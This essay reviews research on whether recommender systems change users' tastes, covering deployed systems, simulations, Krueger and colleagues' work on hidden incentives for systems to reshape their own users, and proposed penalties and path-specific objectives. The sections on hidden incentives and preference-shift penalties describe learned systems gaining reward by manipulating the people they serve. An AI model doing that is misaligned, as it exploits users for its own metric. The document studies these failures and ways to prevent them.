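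Some recommenders use reinforcement learning without planning ahead. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system whose training rewards recommendations that get a high "P-Score" from a scoring model. Adding this reward increased watch time in the main app by 0.21%. But Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that this training makes the recommender agree with the scoring model rather than optimise long-term reward.

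Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI arm of the Russian social network VK, built a music recommender that does plan ahead. It counts a like as 1 and a complete listen as 0.1, and adds up these rewards over a session with a discount factor of 0.9. That discount factor would be high enough to favour B in the two-topic example. They tested the recommender only on past listening records, with a model that simulated listeners' reactions.

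Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, widely uses a simpler method. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which gives each recommended Pin credit for what the user does later that day, such as saving or downloading other Pins. Actions further down the sequence add less credit. An ordinary prediction model learns to estimate this credit, so Pinterest doesn't need to train a policy with reinforcement learning. In home feed tests lasting three to four weeks, one version increased weekly active users by about 0.1%.

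The change in the two-topic example takes only ten items, so a few hours or one session would be long enough for a recommender to benefit from it. But if tastes take months to change, most of these systems would give a recommendation little or no credit for the later clicks.

### Learning from an older recommender's choices

Even with a long enough horizon, training may not find the strategy of showing only B. The first B item gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than an A item would, but it raises the click probability of each later B item by 0.1. It therefore increases total expected clicks only if more than three of the nine remaining items are about B.

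If the company's current recommender almost always shows A, its logs will contain only a few B items, each followed by a return to A, so showing B will look like a loss. A new system that values each item by what followed it in these logs will keep showing A. But if the logs come from a recommender that shows both topics equally often, each first B item is followed by an average of 4.5 more B items. Those add about 0.45 clicks, more than the 0.3 lost on the first one, so the new system will start with B.

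Several of the deployed systems share this limitation. In the live YouTube test, Ie and colleagues used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the reward assuming the existing policy continues. Q-learning assumes the best action at every later step, so the agent in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation could credit an opposing post with clicks that depended on later changes to its own policy. Chen and colleagues correct for the difference between the old and new recommenders, but only for the item they are evaluating, not for later ones. Pinterest's system credits a recommendation with whatever followed it in the logs. Matveev and colleagues also correct for several later recommendations, and report that this increases the expected reward in their offline tests.

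Repeated retraining could still lead gradually to the same strategy. If a new version shows B slightly more often, perhaps to users who already like it, the next logs will contain more runs of B items, and the estimated value of showing B will rise. Ie and colleagues describe their cycle of training and serving as a way to improve the policy step by step. The published systems could still learn a strategy that loses clicks for a while, though they are less likely to do so than the simulated one.

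### Higher retention does not show changed tastes

Planning ahead can also increase engagement without changing anyone. Suppose a quarter of users click on 80% of B items, the rest never click on any, and these tastes are fixed. The average click rate for B is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for A, so a myopic recommender shows everyone A. A recommender that plans over ten items can show B first. If the user clicks, which happens one time in five, she must like B, and the recommender shows her nine more B items. Otherwise it switches to A. This yields an average of 0.2 + 0.2 × 7.2 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.24 clicks, compared with 5.0 from showing only A. Ie and colleagues mention this kind of probing as one of the benefits of looking ahead.

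Pinterest also gained from penalizing Pins that people open and abandon almost immediately, so that they were shown less often. The first version of the penalty used a one-second limit for everyone. Overall results for the home feed were good, but over a longer period, retention and engagement were worse among less active users. Lowering the limit to half a second for this group fixed the problem, and total time spent on the service rose by 0.35%. The simplest explanation for the increase is that people saw fewer Pins that didn't interest them, which doesn't require any change in taste.

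Another of Pinterest's rewards comes much closer to encouraging new interests. Wang and colleagues doubled the training weight of Pins that a user engaged with and that were unlike any of her established interests. They reasoned that people stay with Pinterest partly because they find new uses for it. In the test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more such uses increased by 0.18%. Someone who had only looked for recipes, for example, might begin saving ideas for a garden. She may have wanted a garden all along, or the Pins may have given her the idea. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured engagement within the altered feed.

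Pinterest also chose its rewards by studying people who used the service at most one day a week and looking for behaviour that predicted who would soon be active at least three days a week, as about 4% were. This method selects for frequent use, which can grow out of habit without any change in which Pins a person prefers. It also relies on correlation. People who save more Pins may come back more often because they already have a project in mind, not because saving brings them back.

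*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a longer test on Pinterest, which trained its recommender to suggest Pins that people would save and come back to. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on previously saved Pins rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. The increase was larger for returns within seven days than for same-day returns, which the paper presents as an effect that builds up over time. The cause could be a growing habit, a stronger interest in the saved subjects, or just better suggestions.

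Companies could find out by showing both groups the same short set of items at the end of the trial, which the sleep-reminder study did not do. With 12 million people in each group, they could detect even a very small shift in taste.

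## Can a recommender that does not plan ahead still change its users?

A myopic recommender, trained only for the next click, gains nothing from changing a user's taste, but it can still do so by accident. In the two-topic example, it shows only A, which the user clicks on half the time. Many recommenders also show a few random items, in case they have missed something people like. If the user happens to be shown four B items this way, her click rate on B rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the recommender will stay with B because she is now more likely to click on it than on A.

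If the recommender picks a topic at random for one item in ten, it shows B about once in twenty items, so she sees her fourth B item after about eighty items on average. The recommender also has to detect the change. If it uses B's average click rate since the beginning, it needs about eight B items, because the low early rates hold the average down. If it gives recent clicks more weight, it needs fewer.

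The example assumes that seeing B increases her taste for it. Researchers have studied several assumptions of this type, as well as the case where tastes don't change.

### Interests that run to extremes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if she is interested and negative if she isn't. They call her interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. In weak degeneracy, the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may shrink again. In strong degeneracy, it grows without limit.

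Weak degeneracy occurs, roughly, if high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest some chance of falling further. This condition is too easy to meet to mean much. Even a user whose interest keeps returning to neutral meets it, because over unlimited time every unlikely run of events eventually happens. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single step exceeds a fixed size and that, far enough from neutral, the average step moves interest further away by at least some minimum amount.

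In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in it. A click adds a fixed amount to μ, and ignoring the item subtracts the same amount. Each item's amount is a random number between −0.01 and 0.01, so interest changes slowly. Even at 0.01, the click rate takes about 160 showings to rise from 73% to 88%. The formula implies that interest goes to an extreme only for items with positive amounts, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does so for every item. For the other half, each click reduces interest, as with a joke heard too often, and interest drifts back towards neutral.

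They compared five recommenders, each of which showed five items out of 100 at every one of 5,000 steps:

- The "Optimal Oracle" showed the items with the highest amounts, which is the best strategy for long-run clicks. It changed interests fastest.
- The "Oracle" knew the user's current interests exactly and showed her current favourites. It came next.
- Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods that learn from clicks while still trying items they know little about, came third and fourth.
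- Random recommendations changed interests slowest, but still changed them.

Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed to about five items. The Oracle, which never planned ahead, still drove users' interests to extremes, and did so faster than the methods with less accurate knowledge. Planning ahead made the drift faster. Adding a little noise to the Oracle's choices also sped up the drift, because the noise sometimes led it to items whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again.

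Jiang and colleagues' best remedy is to keep exploring and adding new items, so that no item comes up often enough for interest in it to grow without limit. When the pool grew in proportion to the number of items shown, Thompson sampling stopped pushing interests further from where they started, but the two oracles continued to do so. A video service constantly receives new videos, but an "item" in this model can also be a category, and the supply of categories doesn't grow that way. The model also leaves out any influence between users or between items.

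### Amplification at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues studied a similar loop at Facebook in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). The team's summary for Facebook's research site, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the condition for amplification. Users must drift, even slightly, towards recommended items they like and away from those they don't, and nothing outside the loop may intervene. Their preferences then have no fixed point, meaning that every round of recommendations changes them.

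In the simulations, if a user was more than 50% likely to react well to an item, that probability rose towards 100%. Otherwise, it fell towards 0%. The speed depended on a parameter β, which sets how strongly the recommender favours items with high scores. At a high β, the recommender shows almost only the top items, and amplification is strong. A category that makes up very little of the catalogue can also take up more of a user's feed if the user starts with some liking for it.

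The team also ran a live test on a large video recommender, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who consistently saw many of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2% according to the summary, or "up to 2%" according to the paper's abstract. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the length of the test.

This result shows that a company can reduce exposure without losing engagement. The team reports clicks and viewing rather than tastes, so the result does not test amplification. It also fits the model rather badly, because if the recommender had built up a strong taste for these videos, taking them away should have reduced engagement, at least at first. The rise suggests that some of these people had been getting more of the videos than they wanted, perhaps because they clicked on them without enjoying them much.

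### How hard it is to leave tastes alone

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's preferences as a list of numbers p, one for each attribute an item can have, and each item as a similar list q. The user's liking for the item is p·q, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. After each item, preferences change as follows:

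new p = p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1

The parameter η (eta) sets how easily the user's preferences change. They move towards a recommended item if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Suppose a user's liking is 0.6 for baking and 0.8 for gardening, η is 0.1, and the recommender shows only baking videos. These values change to 0.64 and 0.77 after one video and to 0.98 and 0.19 after twenty, so she has gone from preferring gardening to hardly caring about it. This result depends on the rescaling, which builds in the assumption that one taste can grow only at the expense of others.

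In this model, a recommender can easily get high ratings by picking any item the user likes even a little and repeating it until she loves it. Its regret, the total gap between the ratings it gets and perfect ratings, stays below a fixed limit however long she stays. Such a recommender changes its users while learning very little about them. If it shows everybody the available item closest to their taste, people who started with slightly different tastes all end up preferring the same item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

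They then ask how a recommender could keep preferences where they started. Always showing the item closest to the user's tastes fails, because the user still moves towards it. A random mix can work better. Imagine tastes as compass directions, with a user facing 45° and items at 15° and 75°. If the recommender shows each item half the time, their pulls cancel out on average. If chance turns the user slightly towards one item, the mix brings the user back towards 45°.

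Items that are too far apart have the opposite effect. With items at −10° and 100°, a small turn towards one makes her like it more and the other less, so the stronger pull carries her further away. In general, the recommender must choose showing probabilities α (alpha) so that the user's original direction is the one that the matrix

M = Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ

stretches most. This is possible only if the service has a rich enough set of items close to her taste. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee also assumes that people become less impressionable over time. If η stays constant, her preferences keep shifting with each random item.

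The recommender also has to estimate her original preferences, and it can only do so by showing her items, which changes her preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact reactions to sufficiently varied items contain enough information, at least locally, to recover the original preferences. They leave the realistic case of noisy reactions to future work.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of changing preferences into those that researchers borrow from existing theory and those they learn from data. Dean and Morgenstern borrowed their rule from a model of opinion polarisation, so their results show what would follow if people changed this way. They also cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations. This boredom would work against the loop, because a recommender that kept showing baking videos would lose clicks.

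### Acting alike without wanting the same things

Researchers also simulate feedback loops in which nobody's taste changes. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes loops in which users change their preferences from loops in which recommendations change only the model's training data. It focuses on the second kind. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that even small distortions can compound over time in these loops.

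Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each picked one item per time step. An item's value to a user never changed. Users knew almost exactly what they would like, but favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the item in first place only if it was about six times as valuable.

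The researchers measured how similarly two users behaved by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. They compared this with the overlap between the same users under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained each recommender once, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it at every step on the choices it had influenced, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal. This excess similarity grew with each round, without a matching gain in value to users. Users whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours' also tended to get less value.

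In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran twenty rounds of recommendation and retraining on a million film ratings from MovieLens. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, and the genre profiles of men and women converged. Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings, and the women's profiles changed more than the men's.

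Mansoury and colleagues stress that these profiles show how the system represents users, and that users' actual preferences may not have changed. The simulated users' chance of accepting a film depended only on its place in the list, not on its genre, so their records were bound to follow the recommendations. The simulation therefore measures how far the records would drift if people chose films only by their place in the list.

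Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (May 2026), simulate even more passive users. In each round, every user picks one of thirty recommendations at random and usually rates it around four stars. Across eight algorithms and four datasets, some algorithms again reduced diversity and made popular items more dominant. The researchers also tested two corrections that reorder the list, one by favouring less popular items and the other by matching the popularity of the recommendations to that of the user's past choices. With suitable settings, the benefits lasted through repeated retraining.

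Users who choose for themselves can weaken a feedback loop. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models extreme topics as appealing strongly to a few people and little to everyone else. A user who blindly followed the recommendations would reach these topics, but most simulated users choose something they like better, and the recommender can end up showing extreme topics less. This would help explain why automated audits of YouTube found paths to extreme channels that few real viewers took.

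### Incentives that training hides

In the models above, a myopic recommender changes people, or their records, as a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examine whether a system intended to be myopic could still learn to benefit from changing its users.

They introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause one by changing who uses the service or by changing what those users want. Such a shift can be good. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake also changes its own data, and prevents the crashes it predicted. But a recommender that a company judges by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve in an unintended way, by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use three terms for how such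 an incentive relates to a learner, meaning the system in training:

- The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance, given enough ability and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

Suppose moderate readers of a news site are harder to predict than partisan ones. The recommender then has an incentive to drive moderates away. Myopic training may hide this incentive, because it never rewards the learner for who comes back tomorrow. A change in the training method could reveal the incentive, but the learner still might not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles put moderates off.

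A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the ability, so Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

The first is a prediction task. At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number will be zero at the next step. If the numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. A learner fails the test if it makes the worse guess to make the next step easier.

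The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperating, like showing the first B item in the two-topic example, gives up reward now for more later. The learner's discount factor is zero, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

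### How selection revealed the incentive

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and it can also randomly change settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed.

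Each learner still adjusted itself only to its latest reward, but the selection step compared learners after their earlier choices had taken effect. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round was in a better position, so it scored higher and was more likely to be kept. Selection therefore favored cooperation because of its later benefit, which no learner's own updates took into account.

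Learners sometimes failed even when the training selected among them after every round, based only on that round's reward. Suppose five learners cooperate and one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the training replaces one of them with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected the round before. A round later, both defectors earn −0.5, and the training starts copying cooperators again.

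Even a learner with no selection step can fail. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, and in 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time. The learner had no record of its previous move but usually repeated it. Cooperation therefore mostly followed cooperation and received a reward of 0, while defection mostly followed defection and received −0.5, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting. This happened only from a particular starting point the researchers had set up, but it persisted in much longer runs. A recommender could make a similar mistake if it estimated B's appeal mainly from people who had already seen a lot of B.

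Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves it to a different copy at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training and made every Q-learning run pass. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

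### A news site with ten kinds of reader

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. Readers who like the top article's topic become more likely to return, and their interest in that topic always increases. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article the reader will click on.

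The researchers built the site so that it changes its readers whichever training method they use. They tested whether population-based training, which selected among twenty learners every ten steps by how accurately they predicted clicks, would change readers more. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left.

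Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training among learners with low accuracy, and more change only among those above about 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. The 60% figure comes from this toy site and can't be applied to a real service. The results also depended on readers leaving or returning faster than their interests changed.

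Here, context swapping did not significantly reduce the changes caused by population-based training, and it made learning worse when population-based training was not used. The twenty copies of the site started with identical readers, but the readers came to differ between copies, so what a learner had learned on one copy could be wrong on the next. In the unit tests, the copies stayed similar enough for swapping to work. Real groups of users also differ and change, so swapping would probably have the same problem on a real service.

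### What myopia protects against

Making a recommender myopic removes the most direct reward for changing people and can limit how much it changes them. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulated nutrition coach by Vandeputte and colleagues, in which strategies that planned ahead changed behaviour more effectively than myopic ones. But a greedy system can still drift into changing users' tastes, as with the four chance B items, and setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that the whole training process is myopic.

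A company's own testing could have the same effect as population-based training. Suppose two versions of the recommender in the two-topic example are both greedy, but a bug makes one of them show every new user four B items first. The buggy version has fewer expected clicks than the other after four items (1.4 versus 2.0) but more after ten (6.2 versus 5.0). A company that compares them after ten items will release the version that changes users' tastes, although neither version plans ahead and nobody at the company intended the change. Pinterest and Kuaishou choose between versions using tests that last weeks or measure weekly retention, so their choices depend on more than immediate clicks. Moving users between versions during a test would hide the buggy version's advantage, but it would also hide the benefits of a version that people return to because it is better.

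In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), Carroll and colleagues argue that even recommenders that do not plan ahead can cause systematic and undesirable changes in preferences. They propose estimating these changes so that a capable system can avoid the undesirable ones, and prefer this to limiting what a recommender can do.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the first kind, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument. Dean and Morgenstern's random mix is of the second kind. If a friend taught a gardener to make bread and she began to enjoy baking, a recommender that aimed to keep her original tastes would pull her back towards gardening.

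## Can preference changes be predicted and penalised before release?

Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new recommender would change people's preferences before it is released, using records of how people responded to earlier recommenders. Measuring the change after release would be too late to prevent it. With an estimate beforehand, a company could reject a candidate that would shift preferences in a worrying way, or train it to avoid doing so.

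### Inferring preferences from lists and choices

In their model, each user has an internal state that contains everything her later behaviour depends on, including her preferences and what she expects the feed to show. Each list of recommendations changes this state. The company sees only the lists and what she chose from them.

As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a preference u and an item x are both lists of numbers, and u·x is the item's value to the user. Users choose by a version of the softmax formula, which economists call a logit model:

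probability of choosing x ∝ share of x in the list × e^(β u·x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A higher β (beta) makes choices follow value more closely, so it has the opposite effect to the softmax's τ. Carroll and colleagues assume that the company knows this formula, including β, but not how preferences change, which a transformer has to learn from past histories.

After each step in a history, the transformer gives probabilities for what the user's preferences are now. The choice model turns these into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list. Suppose the transformer gives a 60% chance that she mainly likes baking and a 40% chance that she mainly likes football. She would pick a baking video 80% of the time in the first case and 30% of the time in the second. The predicted chance that she picks a baking video is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. If she picks one,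 training adjusts the transformer to give baking more weight after histories like hers. Over thousands of histories, the transformer also has to learn how lists change preferences, because otherwise its predictions for people who have seen a lot of baking will be wrong.

The company can then simulate a recommender it has never released:

1. The new recommender picks a list, based on the user's history so far.
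2. The network and the choice model give the probability of each choice, and the program draws one at random.
3. The program adds the list and the choice to the history and goes back to the start.

Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of users' preferences at any later step.

A forecast that starts from today misses any change that has already happened. If an earlier recommender pushed someone to an extreme, she may hardly change under the new one, which will then look harmless. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's starting preferences from her later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have changed under a different recommender. In their tests, the estimates of starting preferences were about as accurate as those from exact calculation. The predictions of change under a different recommender were somewhat worse.

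### Measuring a shift against a "safe" one

Somebody still has to decide which predicted changes are bad. Instead of trying to list them, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", changes they consider unlikely to do much harm, and treat a large departure from these as a warning. The list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete, so the method will sometimes flag a harmless recommender.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. The first is no change from the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude standard because people change their minds all the time. The second is natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how a person's tastes would develop if she could see and take in everything available rather than a short, biased list. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they instead use the preferences she would develop with random recommendations.

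The distance between the shift a recommender causes and a safe shift is

D = Σ (value of the chosen item under her actual preferences − its value under the safe preferences)

with the sum running over every item she chooses. In the two-topic example, showing only B for ten items yields 6.2 expected clicks. If the user's taste for B had stayed at its initial 0.2, the same items would have yielded 2.0, so D is 4.2. Showing only A gives a D of 0.

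This formula measures only the items a person chooses. If a recommender shows someone only football until she stops caring about opera, D can still be 0, because she likes football as much as before.

The penalised objective is total engagement minus a multiple of each distance. After collecting terms, this is the same as rewarding the recommender at every step for

value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

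where ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) are weights that the designer sets. Carroll and colleagues set both to 1. That is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement, apart from an overall scale.

### A test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues simulated the users because nobody could check whether preferences estimated for real people were right. The network still learned only from the lists users were shown and the choices they made, as it would on a real service.

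Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users' preferences start near 130° and then change by a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues. Roughly, users expect later lists of items to resemble whatever is most common in the current one, and drift towards preferences that would make such lists more rewarding.

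Two regions, around 80° and 270°, attract users because people there choose more consistently. The parameter β, which measures this consistency, is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Given a list with equal amounts of every type of item, a user at 80° would choose items worth 0.45 on average, compared with 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender that counts engagement therefore gains by moving people from 130° to 270°, even though 80° is much closer.

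The team used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, three quarters for training and a quarter for testing. The recommenders chose between six lists, each centred on a different direction. Training each recommender took less than half an hour on a laptop.

With random recommendations, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards one of the two regions. The long-horizon recommender (discount factor 0.99) moved almost all users' preferences to the other region. The myopic recommender (discount factor 0) pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

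To test the penalty separately from the quality of the estimates, Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of the simulated users. Each number is a total over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
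| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users chose had, on average, no value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, that average rose to 6.21 and users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

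Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight expense. A drop of that size would be a large loss for a real company, given that Kuaishou thought a 0.131% gain in watch time worth publishing. The loss may be smaller on a real service, because they deliberately built a simulation in which changing people's preferences greatly increases engagement.

The penalised myopic recommender might appeal more to a company because it kept 83% of the long-horizon recommender's engagement and had twice its sum. It even got more engagement than the unpenalised myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues put little weight on this, since optimising the penalised objective only one step ahead makes a recommender behave somewhat arbitrarily.

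The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this same sum, so a high sum shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the sum is a good measure of users' interests. For example, the penalised long-horizon recommender has a D of −0.93 from initial preferences, because its users' choices suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. A negative distance is odd, and it raises the recommender's sum.

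### How far off the estimates were

A real company would have to use the network's estimates in place of users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored the long-horizon recommenders with both. They also trained a second pair entirely on the network's simulated users, as a company would if it did not want to experiment on people.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
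|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, unpenalised | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the network's users, unpenalised | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the network's users, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The most encouraging result is that the penalised recommender trained on the network's users did almost as well with the true users as the one trained on them directly. The estimates correctly put both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the estimated ranking matches the true one, but the estimates reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders.

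The errors are largest for the recommenders that a company would most need to catch. The estimate for the worst one is more than twice its true sum. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the true users, the network also estimated the value under natural preferences as 2.05, when it was −1.09. Estimates that rank candidates correctly could still mislead a company that releases any recommender above a fixed score.

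The network also underestimated how much the penalty reduces engagement. For the pair whose true loss was 30%, it estimated engagement of 5.58 without the penalty and 5.42 with it, a loss of 3%.

The likely reason is that the training histories contained nothing like the behaviour of an unpenalised long-horizon recommender. In half of the histories, an earlier recommender had picked each list at random from 72 possible lists, centred on 36 directions. The chance that all ten lists in such a history were centred within 30° of 270° is less than one in ten million. In the other half, the recommender mostly showed a list with equal amounts of everything. The network was therefore extrapolating when it predicted what happens to people who see the same sort of thing ten times in a row.

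### What a fixed penalty does in the two-topic example

Suppose the recommender in the two-topic example is rewarded equally for the clicks it gets and the clicks it would have got if the user's tastes had never changed. Over ten items, A earns 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 and B earns 6.2 + 2.0 = 8.2. The penalty therefore makes the recommender show A, even though B gets more clicks.

The penalty stops working in longer feeds. Once the user's click rate for B has reached 90%, each further B item earns 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, while an A item always earns 1.0. The early B items earn 2.1 less in total than A items would, so showing only B earns more than showing only A in any feed longer than 28 items. Without the penalty, the threshold was seven items, so at this weight the penalty only raises the feed length at which the system gains by changing the user's preferences.

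A penalty weight above 4/3 would prevent the system from moving the user to B, however long the feed. This threshold is the ratio of the 0.4 clicks per item that the move gains in the long run to the 0.3 it loses by the standard of her initial tastes. But a company could calculate it only if it already knew how far her taste can move. If her click rate for B could rise only to 70%, a weight of 2/3 would be enough.

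Choosing a very high weight to be safe causes a different problem. Suppose a friend gets the user interested in B, so she now clicks on 70% of B items before the recommender has shown her any. With a weight of 4/3 on her initial preferences, an A item scores 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 and a B item scores 0.7 + 0.27 = 0.97, so the recommender keeps showing her A even though she now prefers B.

The natural baseline is supposed to allow for changes like this, but in the two-topic example it makes the penalty weaker. A random recommender shows B half the time, and each B item raises her taste for it, so her "natural" preferences also end up at 90% for B. If the reward includes this third term with equal weight, showing only B beats showing only A after 16 items instead of 28. Random recommendations approximate no influence well only if exposure itself doesn't change people much.

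### What a real service would need

The method needs the right choice model. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β, it still estimated preferences nearly as well, though larger errors in β made the estimates worse. The wrong choice model also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a company can observe, so a company could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts best.

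Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can lead to the same choices, in which case this check fails. This caused no trouble in their simulation, probably because the simulation rules out the most obvious case, where stronger liking is confused with more consistent choosing. Every simulated preference is a direction with no strength, and β is known. On a real service the two can be confused, as in the earlier example of people who scroll with the television on. The simulated users also have to choose something from every list, although Carroll and colleagues point out that adding a "nothing" option would be easy.

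The past data must also include the kinds of recommendations the new recommender will make. Carroll and colleagues expect real companies' logs to come from many different recommenders, which would help. But Luo and colleagues call a recommender's ordinary data "self-censoring", because they contain little about subjects the recommender seldom shows. A network trained on such logs will also learn little about those subjects. Randomising part of some users' feeds would supply the missing data, but the company would need whole runs of unusual lists rather than single random items, because preference changes build up over time.

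Finally, there is no record of real users' true preferences to compare with the estimates. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts people's behaviour well, its estimates of their preferences deserve some trust. The sleep-reminder campaign is a hard case for this view, because users would watch the same things whether the recommender discovered their taste or created it. Carroll and colleagues also note that real preferences may depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to capture, and that preferences inferred from momentary choices may miss what a person wants in the long run.

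### Removing the incentive instead

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reward for changing people, so that no penalty is needed. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate steering. Political beliefs are an example. Ranking people's beliefs from better to worse may be unethical, and even if it weren't, few people would trust a software designer to do it.

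A recommendation can affect later clicks by changing the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues remove this causal path from the training objective. They score each recommendation by the total reward it would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would have after some default recommendation. Other long-term effects still count, so unlike a myopic recommender, this one can earn reward when good suggestions bring people back.

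Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Their agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing, and it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

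In the two-topic example, the recommender would choose as if the user's taste for B would stay at its current level. It would show A in a feed of any length, since her taste for A (0.5) is higher than her taste for B (0.2), and nobody has to choose a weight. If a friend raises her taste for B to 0.7, the recommender switches to B. But it would also switch if a few B items shown by chance had raised her taste to 0.6, and showing more B would then raise it to 0.9, even though the recommender no longer benefits from the change.

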